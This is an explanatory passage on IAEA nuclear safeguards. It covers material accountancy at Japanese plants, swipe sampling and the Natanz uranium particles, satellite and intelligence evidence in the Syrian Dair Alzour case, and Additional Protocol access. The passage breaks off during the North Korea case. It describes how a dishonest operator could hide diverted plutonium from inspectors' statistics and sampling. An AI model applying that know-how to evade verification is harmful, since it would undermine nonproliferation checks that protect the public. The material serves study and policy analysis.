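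PNC eventually agreed to stop the plant, recover the powder and replace the old glove boxes, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996, eight years after staff first noticed the problem and two and a half years after it became public, PNC announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for. That amount could still exceed one significant quantity.

### The shortfall at the Tokai reprocessing plant

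In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The government denied that anybody could have removed the plutonium illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall was about 3% of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted, or more than 25 significant quantities.

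The 206 kg was a cumulative shipper/receiver difference, not a MUF in the strict sense. *核燃料サイクル開発機構東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), explains how it arose. The power stations had calculated the plutonium in their used fuel with computer models of the reactor rather than measuring it. The reprocessing plant chopped up the fuel, dissolved it and measured the plutonium in a tank. The operator then subtracted the measured amounts from the calculated ones.

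A working group of the government, the IAEA and the plant's operator looked for the difference. On 1 April 2003 the ministry published the result:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Undissolved residue that staff washed off filters into the liquid waste, bypassing the measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay between leaving the power station and the measurement | 29 kg |
| Plutonium stuck to the empty metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
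| Remaining difference | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor calculations. It said the IAEA had confirmed the revised figures.

Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know the three corrections so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure. The ministry's report gives a method for each correction but no margin of error. The largest correction has the best support, because the IAEA's own samples of the liquid waste did not match the operator's declarations. The remaining shortfall of 59 kg may be within the expected error for 25 years of operation, but it is also more than seven significant quantities, and the accounts alone cannot rule out a loss of that size.

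The IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the waste randomly, and Japan received the results in 1998, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. Studies continued until 2000, and the corrected accounts followed in 2003. The ministry acknowledged that the correction had taken too long and promised to respond faster in future.

IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei remained confident that nobody had diverted material. MEXT based the same conclusion partly on evidence outside the accounts, including inspections, surveillance and checks on the plant's design. Japan is not among Heinonen's eight cases, whereas mismatches in North Korea's plutonium and in the uranium at Iran's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory both became part of cases that went to the Security Council.

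### What the IAEA adds to the statistics

The operator supplies the figures from which the IAEA calculates MUF, so a dishonest operator could hide missing material by falsifying them. If somebody takes 8 kg from a store and the records still show full containers, MUF does not change. Inspectors can detect this only by measuring containers themselves and comparing the results with the operator's figures. The IAEA adds up the differences and tests whether measurement error can explain them, much as it tests MUF.

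Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they choose containers at random. The glossary gives a formula for how many they need:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the loss and d is the smallest number of containers a diverter would have to empty. If a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter must empty at least four to obtain 8 kg. For a 95% chance of picking at least one of the emptied containers, inspectors must measure 53 containers.

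A diverter could instead take 80 grams from each of the 100 containers. Every container inspectors chose would then have material missing, but they would have to detect a shortfall of 4%. Inspectors therefore use quick checks on many containers to find empty ones and more precise measurements on a few to find small shortfalls.

An operator can also keep the inventory records truthful and let the missing plutonium appear as MUF, hoping it will pass for measurement error. Or the operator can overstate the amount lost to waste, which brings MUF back towards zero. The IAEA counters these methods by looking at trends over several years and checking the waste figures.

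Process monitoring can show what happened between inventories. Instruments in the tanks record the level, density and temperature of the liquid, and inspectors check whether the pattern fits the operations the plant has declared. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts for 25 tanks. These readings resolved discrepancies on several occasions, and Ehinger and Johnson note that an operator would have had to falsify many charts consistently to deceive the inspectors. At Rokkasho, the IAEA judged that slightly fewer than 100 of the hundreds of vessels mattered for safeguards, and its inspectors took part in calibrating them. The inspectors also scanned the pipework with lasers so that later inspectors could look for changes.

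Seals can show whether anybody has opened a tank or container, and cameras can record the movement of used fuel from its storage pool to the machines that cut it up. Neither measures plutonium, and many parts of a reprocessing plant have more pipes, valves and pumps than cameras or seals can cover.

Even a large loss can take months to detect, as a leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in northern England showed. Liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium escaped from a broken pipe and collected inside the plant. The operator's safeguards staff noticed the first sign, an abnormal shipper/receiver difference, in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. Staff found the leak a month later. The operator and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate responsible for the plant, had said in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully working there.

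The IAEA's independence is also limited. It shares its laboratory at Rokkasho with the operator, partly to save money, which creates opportunities for tampering. The team that designed the safeguards there considered full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator the most important condition for success. Lyman objects that such a system would probably fail if the state or the operator were hostile, which is when the IAEA would need it most.

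## Environmental samples and what particles can show

A material balance can reveal a loss only of material recorded in the operator's books. To look for uranium or plutonium that a state has never declared, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloth and send the dust to a laboratory. Work with nuclear material releases tiny particles, which settle on floors, machines and air ducts and are very hard to remove. According to the IAEA, the method began when inspectors wiped items from a destroyed nuclear plant with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, which was evidence of what the plant had handled.

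### From the swipe to the laboratory

Inspectors carry kits of clean cotton swipes, each 10 cm square. They rub a swipe over a surface where dust has probably collected, then seal it in plastic bags. They usually take several swipes from the same place so that more than one laboratory can analyse a sample.

The swipes go first to the IAEA's Environmental Sample Laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff there screen them for radioactivity and give each a code before sending them on, according to an interview in Spectroscopy (2025), a trade magazine. The code hides the country of origin from the outside analysts, which matters because many of them work for governments with an interest in the result. In 2025, the IAEA network had 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and at the European Commission. Some analyse only samples of nuclear material,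 not swipes.

The IAEA needs this network to analyse its environmental samples. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, written when the network had 25 laboratories, reported that the IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf could handle no more than 20% of them.

The IAEA has collected about 15,000 environmental samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries. It says laboratories analyse over 400 a year on average. The 2025 total of almost 1,000 samples probably also includes samples of nuclear material.

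The agency tracks how long each stage takes, but its 2025 account of the laboratories gives no turnaround times. In Iran in 2003, the Secretariat had results for swipes from one workshop about five weeks after inspectors took them. Some swipes from another site were still with the laboratories more than two months after inspectors finished collecting them.

### How analysts read the isotopes

In bulk analysis, the laboratory measures all the uranium and plutonium on a swipe together. In particle analysis, it removes individual particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measures each one. The IAEA typically orders both at the same time.

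One instrument for measuring particles, the secondary ion mass spectrometer, fires a beam of ions at a particle to knock charged atoms off its surface. A magnet bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply than those of heavier ones, so detectors can count each isotope separately.

Bulk analysis is good at finding faint traces spread across a swipe, but it gives only the average enrichment. Suppose a swipe holds 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 80%. The average is about 0.8% uranium-235, barely above the natural level of 0.7%. Particle analysis can show that one particle is enriched to 80%, if the analysts find it.

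Several measurements help analysts work out a particle's history:

| Measurement | What it can indicate |
|---|---|
| Share of uranium-235 | Whether the uranium is depleted, natural, low enriched or highly enriched |
| Uranium-236, almost absent in nature | Some of the uranium has been in a reactor |
| Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | How long the fuel stayed in the reactor |
| Fluorine alongside the uranium | Contact with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use |
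| Products of radioactive decay | Time since somebody last purified the material |

Enriched particles from two plants can have the same share of uranium-235 but different amounts of uranium-234 and uranium-236, because the plants started with different uranium. Analysts can therefore compare a particle of unknown origin with samples from a known source.

Age is much harder to measure. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. If 1% of them are uranium-234, as in some highly enriched uranium, about 7,000 will have decayed to thorium-230 after 20 years. In a natural uranium particle of the same size, only about 40 will have decayed. In 2025, the IAEA's laboratory and others in the network were still developing methods for dating uranium particles.

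### What a particle cannot show

A particle's age is the time since its material was last chemically purified. Even a perfect age measurement would not show when the particle reached the place where inspectors found it. A particle from uranium purified in 1985 could have arrived on a machine in 1995 or on somebody's shoes in 2002.

A particle also cannot show how much material there was. The one in the example weighs about five trillionths of a gram, while a significant quantity is measured in kilograms. Heavy contamination throughout a room suggests that people handled more than a trace there, but cleaning and ventilation make it impossible to convert a particle count into kilograms.

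The isotopes in a particle may indicate the type of plant it came from or match a known source, but they cannot identify who brought it. Used equipment, containers and visitors can all carry dust across a border. A swipe that finds nothing does not rule out undeclared nuclear work, since the inspectors may have wiped the wrong surface.

The Secretariat therefore needs an explanation from the state and a way to test it. It needed both for particles found in Egypt, at Dair Alzour in Syria and later at Turquzabad in Iran. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Turquzabad is one of three places for which Iran gave no technically credible explanation.

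### Checks against false results

Besides the check samples from inspectors' hands and clothing, analysts use blanks, which are unused swipes handled the same way as the real ones. Uranium on a blank suggests the kit or the laboratory is contaminated. A second laboratory can repeat an unexpected measurement on another swipe from the same place. The IAEA also runs regular comparison exercises to test whether laboratories get the same results, although its 2025 account does not include the laboratories' scores.

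Analysts then compare the result with what the state has declared. If it declared that a plant enriches uranium to no more than 5%, a particle enriched to 20% is inconsistent with this.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), which the Director General sent to the Board that August, describes two findings of depleted uranium that had very different outcomes. The first came from samples taken at a research reactor's hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, and at a plant for making medical isotopes. Iran's declared inventory included no depleted uranium. Iranian officials suggested that some of it might have come from shielded containers supplied by other countries. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from those countries and concluded that this was possible.

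The second finding was in a sample of uranium tetrafluoride, a compound that plants make as a step toward hexafluoride. Again, the depleted uranium did not match the inventory. This time, after months of denial, Iran admitted that its scientists had made the compound in undeclared experiments, using uranium it had earlier reported as lost in processing.

### The highly enriched particles at Natanz

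In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two centrifuge plants at Natanz, in central Iran. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. Iranian officials said their engineers had been developing the machines since 1997 from published information and had never tested them with uranium.

Inspectors took baseline samples at the smaller plant between March and June, before any uranium arrived, so the swipes should have contained no enriched uranium. The laboratories found highly enriched uranium particles, and the Secretariat gave Iran the results on 11 June.

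The inspectors also wanted to take swipe samples at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, which had made centrifuge parts. In March Iran had kept them out of one building, saying that no keys were available, and it then declined their request to take samples. The IAEA's legal position was weak because, as it acknowledged in June (IAEA, 2003), a state does not have to declare a workshop that only makes centrifuge parts. For its request, the IAEA relied on Iran's promise of transparency.

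Iran refused again in July but let the inspectors take swipes in August. By then the workshop had been considerably modified, which Iran attributed to its conversion into a laboratory. The Secretariat warned that the work could affect the accuracy of the samples, but the swipes still picked up low enriched and highly enriched particles.

Iranian officials said in August that the highly enriched particles must have entered the country on imported centrifuge parts, which meant abandoning their claim that the programme was home-grown. They now said that the programme had begun in 1985, that a foreign intermediary had supplied drawings around 1987 and that Iran had obtained about 2,000 components from abroad. The change of story damaged Iran's credibility, but the new explanation could still be true.

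Alternatively, Iran might have enriched the uranium itself or imported some that was already highly enriched. A US official suggested to Arms Control Today in June that Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride it had imported from China in 1991. The IAEA's own centrifuge experts did not believe that Iran could have reached the level they saw at Natanz without such tests.

In October Iran admitted the enrichment tests. They used 1.9 kg of the imported gas, according to the IAEA's November report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran had previously blamed the gas's disappearance on leaking valves. Iranian officials said the tests had reached only 1.2% enrichment, so the highly enriched particles could not have come from Iran's own enrichment. That argument relied on Iran's own account of how far it had enriched.

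The IAEA had by now found several breaches that did not depend on where the particles came from. Iran had failed to report the centrifuge tests, laser enrichment experiments and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. The November report described a policy of concealment, but said there was no evidence to date that the undeclared work was related to a weapons programme.

### Testing Iran's explanation

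If the particles had come on imported parts, inspectors should find them on those parts. Parts made in Iran should carry only particles that had rubbed off the imports. The Secretariat asked for a list of imported and Iranian-made parts, and for the batches that Iran blamed for the particles. By early November, its inspectors had sampled all the major components and various pieces of manufacturing equipment.

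Inspectors nearly missed some of the most important evidence, the centrifuges from the Kalaye workshop. In early October Iran told them that it had scrapped all of these centrifuges, but it had stored them elsewhere in Tehran and showed them to the inspectors at the end of the month. According to the IAEA (2004), inspectors also took samples in January 2004 at military-site workshops that had made centrifuge parts.

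The results only partly supported Iran's account. In February 2004 the agency reported that the imported parts carried both low enriched and highly enriched uranium, while the Iranian parts carried mainly low enriched uranium. It was not clear why the mixtures differed if all the contamination had the same source. Particles enriched to about 36% came almost entirely from one room at the Kalaye workshop and hardly appeared on the imported parts. The amount of contamination in that room suggested that the room had once held more than a trace of this material.

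Other particles were more highly enriched. A diplomat told the news agency AFP in March that their enrichment was as high as 80%, but that inspectors thought they came from imported equipment, as Dawn's *HEU traces found in Iran* reported.

A better test was to examine similar parts in the country that had supplied Iran's. Much of Iran's equipment came from Pakistan through a black-market network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. If Pakistan had used the parts to enrich uranium before the network sold them, similar parts still in Pakistan should carry particles with the same isotopic ratios as those found in Iran.

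Pakistan's enrichment plants are not under safeguards, so the IAEA had no right to inspect them and needed Pakistan's cooperation. In May 2005, almost two years after Iran received the first results, Pakistan sent centrifuge parts to the agency for sampling.

In September 2005 the IAEA reported that the sampling results tended, on balance, to support Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium was of foreign origin. The agency could not yet explain all the contamination, especially the low-enriched particles.

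The comparison was strong evidence because a secret Iranian plant would have been unlikely to produce the same isotopic ratios as Pakistan's. But Pakistan chose which parts to send, and it had reasons to limit what foreigners learned about its enrichment programme. A match could explain only the particles that matched, so it could not rule out undeclared enrichment elsewhere in Iran. The low enriched particles were harder to attribute because Iran had admitted producing some low enriched uranium itself.

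The Secretariat kept looking for the source of the remaining particles. Its inspectors took samples in another country, at a place where Iran said the supply network had stored the parts. In November 2005 the IAEA was still analysing the low enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones (IAEA 2005), and in early 2007 it described the source of the contamination as unresolved.

In November 2007 the IAEA still had to examine uranium particles from a university in Tehran. It stopped treating the particles as an outstanding issue in February 2008, after finding that Iran's explanation was "not inconsistent" with the data it had, but it continued to look for corroboration.

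## Satellite images, open sources and intelligence from states

Inspectors can take swipe samples only where they can go. For other places, the IAEA depends on satellite images, published documents and information that governments choose to share. In Syria, the IAEA had to base a finding of non-compliance on this kind of evidence and on samples from a single visit.

### What analysts collect

The IAEA buys satellite images from commercial companies. It acquired about 2,800 in 2025, an average of about 15 for each of the 191 states under safeguards, though analysts need far more images of some states than of others. Because anyone can buy these images, the agency can show them to the state it is questioning, which it often cannot do with another government's intelligence.

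Satellite images are most useful for detecting outdoor changes, such as a new road, a trench for pipes or a second fence. They show little of what happens under a roof, and a satellite can miss a week's work between passes.

Scientific papers and patents indicate what a state's researchers know how to do. A patent on a uranium conversion method, for instance, may name an institute that the state has never mentioned to the agency. Trade data can reveal purchases, but most of the goods also have non-nuclear uses. Graphite, for example, slows neutrons in some reactors but is also used in the electrodes of steel furnaces. A graphite import is more significant if the same state has published research on graphite reactors and is putting up a large building beside a river.

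### From a change on an image to a question

An analyst who notices a change first compares older images of the same place to find out when it began and whether it might be only a shadow or a seasonal effect. The analyst then lists possible causes, including innocent ones, and checks each against the state's declarations and the other sources. If more than one explanation remains plausible, the Secretariat can ask the state about it. The state will find it harder to evade a precise question, such as what the building at given coordinates is and why it needs so much cooling water.

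A single image may prove little. In January 2013, during the Syrian civil war, there were reports that Syria had 50 tonnes of uranium and that somebody had cleared an orchard near Marj as-Sultan, outside Damascus. People hiding or moving uranium might clear an orchard, but so might farmers, or soldiers who wanted a clear line of fire. The written sources were no more conclusive. A commentator for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American research institute, asked one website for the five rebel videos on which it had based its story. The site's managers could not find them, and instead sent a link to an article that described the videos and added a claim that the uranium was enriched.

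Inspectors eventually found the uranium in 2026. The tonnage in the rumour was roughly right, but the uranium was natural.

### Machine learning and forged evidence

AI already helps IAEA staff find and rank relevant open-source material and review surveillance footage, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 outside experts. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, adds that the agency uses AI on satellite images and scientific publications to check whether declarations are complete. The workshop report rules out letting AI replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

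A ranking can still influence a conclusion. If the software puts an important paper at the bottom of a long list, the analyst may never open it, and nobody will notice the omission. The workshop proposed that the department develop its own tests for software that analyses satellite images, under the conditions of safeguards work. It also proposed considering smaller and more transparent models for sorting text.

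Generative AI has also made evidence easier to forge. The Oak Ridge researchers list manipulated satellite images among the risks, and workshop participants discussed fake video, audio and text. A government could add a building to an image to incriminate a rival, or flood the internet with false reports to discredit a true one. The IAEA can protect itself to some extent by getting images directly from the satellite company and comparing them with another company's. A visit would also soon expose an invented building, if the state let the inspectors in. A forged document is harder to check because there may be no second source to compare it with.

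### Information from other governments

The IAEA's Statute asks members to give the agency information they judge helpful. Members decide what to hand over and when, so the agency may receive only the part of a file that suits the sender.

In 2014 the IAEA described such information as a very small part of what it uses, and its staff check it against other sources. But a single file may start an investigation that lasts for years.

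The IAEA's checks have exposed forgeries. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had supplied them, and the IAEA had compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government.

Accused states object that they cannot answer evidence they are not allowed to see, as Iran did over documents on alleged weapons studies. A state that receives only a summary cannot check the signatures, paper or computer files for forgery. But the government that supplied the intelligence may refuse to release the originals because they could identify an informant.

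The Secretariat answers that it does not take the information at face value, and that the state can explain before the agency draws any conclusion. This is a reasonable protection against careless accusations, but the accused state still cannot test the evidence and must trust the Secretariat's checks without seeing them. The objection is much weaker when inspectors can find evidence that does not depend on the informant, such as particles on a swipe. Finding such evidence requires access, which the agency almost entirely lacked in Syria.

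### The building at Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the desert of eastern Syria. By the end of October, large-scale clearing and levelling had removed or buried the rubble, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018.

The IAEA learned of the allegation that the building had been a nuclear reactor only after the evidence was gone. ElBaradei reported the allegation to the Board on 2 June 2008. Allegedly, the reactor was still being built, with North Korean help, and contained no nuclear material.

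Inspectors visited the site later that month. Their samples contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* recounts that Syria maintained the building had been a non-nuclear military installation and the uranium came from the bombs. The IAEA considered this unlikely. Uranium munitions normally consist of depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than the natural uranium in the samples.

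The particles indicated that processed uranium had been at a place where Syria had declared none, but they did not prove that there had been a reactor. To learn more, the agency needed documents, access to the debris and visits to three other locations allegedly connected with the site. Syria provided no documents to support its account and refused to discuss the matter in substance after the June visit.

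In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, reported that the building was "very likely" to have been a reactor. The Secretariat had found that its features resembled those of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, and that the water supply could have cooled one. It could not reach a conclusion about the other three locations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Amano defended the timing by saying Syria had been given "ample time" to cooperate.

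### The vote and the years without an answer

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance for building a reactor without declaring it and for not supplying its design. Both grounds depended on the building having been a reactor, and the Secretariat had concluded only that it probably was. The Board did not have to establish that the reactor was for weapons or that any fuel had reached it.

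The Board referred the case to the Security Council in the same resolution, by 17 votes to 6. Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela voted against, according to Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*. Eleven members abstained and one was absent. Fewer than half of the Board's 35 members supported the resolution, although it easily won a majority of the votes cast.

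Some delegates from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, were uneasy about the evidence because "very likely" did not mean certain, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) reported after talking to people at the meeting. The same post suggested that China's and Russia's opposition was unsurprising after NATO's intervention in Libya that spring, so the vote does not reliably show how convincing governments found the technical case. Amano had also not called for a special inspection, which would have meant formally demanding access from Syria before the Board voted.

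China and Russia can veto any Security Council resolution, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* pointed out at the time. The Council took no action against Syria over the reactor.

In February 2012 Syria told the IAEA that it would respond in detail later, citing the security situation. It had not done so by August 2023, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). The IAEA kept monitoring Dair Alzour and other sites with satellite images, but its list of Board reports on Syria shows none between 2014 and 2023.

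### What inspectors found when they got in

Syria began to give inspectors more access while President Bashar al-Assad was still in power. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, met Assad in Damascus in March 2024, and Syria let inspectors take samples at the three related locations that year. The samples from one location contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Grossi told the Board in September 2025 that some were consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate to uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel (quoted in Arms Control Today, 2025). *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, a commentary in The Algemeiner, identifies the location as Marj as-Sultan, where the orchard had been.

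By the time the results were ready, rebels had overthrown Assad. The new authorities could not explain the particles, but they allowed inspectors to return in June 2025. On 17 July 2026, the authorities wrote to the IAEA about another undeclared site. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reported that Israel and the United States had been watching a storage site called "Site 99" for two years, and that Israeli officials believed it held material from the reactor project.

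Satellite images could not have shown the uranium at the newly reported site, because it was behind walls. Inspectors had to break through them and squeeze along narrow passages to reach it, Grossi said in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, more than seven significant quantities. About 55 tonnes were in fuel rods, and the rest was scrap and waste, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026).

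Excavation at Dair Alzour meanwhile uncovered the cooling system, which the IAEA judged consistent with that of a reactor. The agency could now also say what the three related locations had been for. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) lists their functions:

- converting uranium or making fuel
- storing construction material
- storing construction material and, according to the plans, reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium

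In its report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA listed the reactor, a fuel plant and a fuel store as facilities that Syria should have declared. Two Reuters stories differed over how certain the agency was. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, wrote that the agency had confirmed the reactor, but the later story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*, still used the words "very likely". The IAEA's list supports the firmer reading because it includes a "nuclear reactor under construction".

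The discoveries bear out the 2011 judgement and the intelligence behind it. They also show that the agency had been unable to see a great deal, including all or a large part of a supply of fuel rods. They were possible because a change of government brought access, which the Board's finding and the referral had failed to secure for years.

Grossi said the reactor's design was very efficient for producing material that could go directly into weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". After Syria filed the missing accounts and design information, the Board resolved by consensus on 9 September 2026 that the country was no longer in non-compliance. The uranium stayed in Syria under IAEA cameras. At the time of the September report, laboratories were still analysing samples from two other places where inspectors had found no nuclear material, and the extent of North Korea's help with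 plutonium separation remained unclear.

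## Complementary access and special inspections

The IAEA has two legal ways to enter a place its inspectors do not routinely visit. If the state has an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can use complementary access, which needs little notice and implies no accusation. If the state has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA has to request a special inspection, which it has almost never done. Syria had no protocol, so when it stopped cooperating over Dair Alzour, a special inspection was the only way to demand entry.

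### Where inspectors may go under the Additional Protocol

A committee of the Board negotiated the protocol in 1996 and 1997, a process that Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, document for the US government. Article 4 forbids the IAEA to check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically". For each visit it needs one of three grounds, and Articles 5 and 6 set out where inspectors may go on each ground and what they may do there:

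| Ground | Places | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Check that there is no undeclared material or activity | Any place on a nuclear site | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, attach seals |
| Check that there is no undeclared material or activity | Uranium mines and ore-processing plants, stocks of ore concentrate, exempted nuclear material, some nuclear waste | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, count and measure nuclear material, read the records on it |
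| Resolve a question or inconsistency | Other declared places, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts or a laboratory that studies reprocessing without nuclear material | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, read production and shipping records |
| Resolve a question or inconsistency | Any other location the IAEA names | Take environmental samples; look around and use detectors only if the samples do not settle the matter |
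| Confirm that a plant has closed for good | Decommissioned plants and other places where people used to work with nuclear material | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, attach seals |

The IAEA does not need a suspicion to visit a place and check for undeclared activity. It chooses places selectively, and its planners use these visits to cover the steps towards a weapon that a state would have to take in secret, according to the IAEA's 2025 report on strengthening safeguards.

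The IAEA's broadest right is to name any other location, including a military base. If Iran had had a protocol in force, the IAEA could have demanded samples from the Kalaye workshop in Tehran instead of relying on Iran's promise of transparency. But if a state is unable to provide access, for instance because its constitution protects a private owner, it need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring place or by other means. The same exception applies to declared places away from nuclear sites, but not to the sites themselves.

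The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and what the inspectors intend to do. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or to check a plant's design, they need to give only two hours' notice to see another building there, or less in exceptional circumstances. The state may send officials to accompany them, provided this causes no delay. It must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so it cannot hold up a visit by delaying a visa application.

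With two hours' notice, laboratory staff have time to lock away documents or move a small item, but hardly enough to remove uranium dust from the floor and air ducts. A day's notice is more useful to someone with something to hide, especially at a place that has never handled nuclear material as a powder or gas.

After the visit, the IAEA has 60 days to tell the state what its inspectors did. If the visit concerned a question or inconsistency, it must also report the results within 30 days of establishing them. The protocol sets no deadline for establishing them.

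### The state's chance to explain

When the IAEA has a question or finds an inconsistency, it must give the state an opportunity to clear the matter up before it asks for access. The IAEA can ask for access first if it considers that delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it still may not draw a conclusion until it has heard the state.

The IAEA makes the decision using its own judgement. Delay would matter little for a large concrete building but a great deal for equipment that fits on a lorry. Iran had time to alter the Kalaye workshop before inspectors could take swipe samples there.

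It can also be too late for access to be worth requesting. The IAEA did not ask to visit Lavisan-Shian, one of four undeclared locations it investigated in Iran. Iran had cleared and levelled the site years before, and the IAEA (2025) judged that complementary access there would have "no verification value". Iran refused access to two of the other locations for months in 2020.

### Managed access

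Article 7 lets the state ask for managed access, which is a visit under restrictions that the state and the IAEA arrange together. The state may ask for it to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets such as a manufacturing process. The first reason can cover the design of a centrifuge, since a visitor who learned it could help another country build one.

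In practice, staff might cover a machine, switch off computer screens, remove papers or lead the inspectors along a fixed route. Inspectors can still check whether a workshop has handled uranium, because they do not need to see the shape of the machines. They can wipe the floor, the ventilation grilles and the outside of a covered machine, and a laboratory can test the wipes for uranium particles.

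The restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from giving credible assurance that there is no undeclared material or activity, or from answering its question. A state that covered every surface in the workshop would break this rule. Less extreme cases are harder to judge because the protocol gives no one the authority to decide on the spot whether a restriction goes too far. Inspectors can accept the restriction, negotiate, or leave and report the problem. The fiercest dispute of this kind concerned Parchin, an Iranian military site where Iranian staff took the swipes themselves under IAEA monitoring in 2015. That visit, however, took place under a separate arrangement, not a protocol.

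### How often inspectors use complementary access

Inspectors carried out 183 complementary accesses in 2018, up from 140 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. These made up about 6% of the 3,011 field verifications in 2018. More than 100 states had a protocol in force, so the average was fewer than two complementary accesses per state.

More recent totals are less informative. The IAEA's summary for 2024 gives no separate figure for complementary access. The agency also counts the days its staff spend in the field, but that total combines inspections, complementary access, design checks, travel and rest (IAEA, 2024).

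The older figures show that complementary access is an ordinary part of inspectors' work. A government that receives a notice therefore has little reason to treat it as an accusation, and its neighbours have little reason to infer anything from it. Even these figures, however, do not show how many visits followed up a suspicion and how many were selective checks.

### Special inspections under a comprehensive agreement

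A comprehensive safeguards agreement provides for three kinds of inspection. According to NTI, routine inspections verify a state's declarations, while ad hoc inspections check its first report and any changes since. The IAEA can carry out special inspections when it considers the information from the state inadequate.

Under paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may carry out a special inspection to verify a special report, which a state must send if, for example, an accident may have caused a loss of nuclear material. It may also do so if the state's information, including its explanations and what inspectors have learned on routine visits, is not adequate for the IAEA to fulfil its responsibilities. An inspection is special if it exceeds the agreed amount of routine inspection, or if it involves information or places that routine and ad hoc inspectors may not see.

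Under paragraph 77, the IAEA and the state must consult at once, and the IAEA may then obtain the additional access "in agreement with the State". If the state does not agree, the dispute can go to arbitration, which could take many months. But under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent" to verify that nobody has diverted material, the state must grant it immediately, whether or not arbitration has begun.

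After the discoveries in Iraq, the Secretariat gave the Board a paper on special inspections in 1991. In February 1992, the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA had the right to carry them out, including at undeclared places, but said it expected them to be rare. Romania invited one later that year to examine what its former government had done, and the IAEA demanded one from North Korea in 1993. No other special inspection at an undeclared location is publicly known.

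The procedure itself discourages use. To justify a request, the Director General has to tell a government that its explanations are inadequate, which other governments will understand as an accusation. If the state refuses, he has to ask the Board to back him, and a defeat there would weaken the next request. Persuading a state to invite inspectors is usually easier. The state can then cooperate without admitting that it had to, but it can also withdraw the invitation without breaking its agreement.

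### North Korea's plutonium, 1992 and 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its first declaration, in May, it listed a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and a large reprocessing plant that it called a radiochemical laboratory. North Korea said that it had used the plant once, in 1990, to separate about 90 grams of plutonium (roughly 1% of a significant quantity) from damaged fuel rods.

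Inspectors began ad hoc inspections later that month to check the declaration. They sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces around the glove boxes where staff had handled the plutonium.

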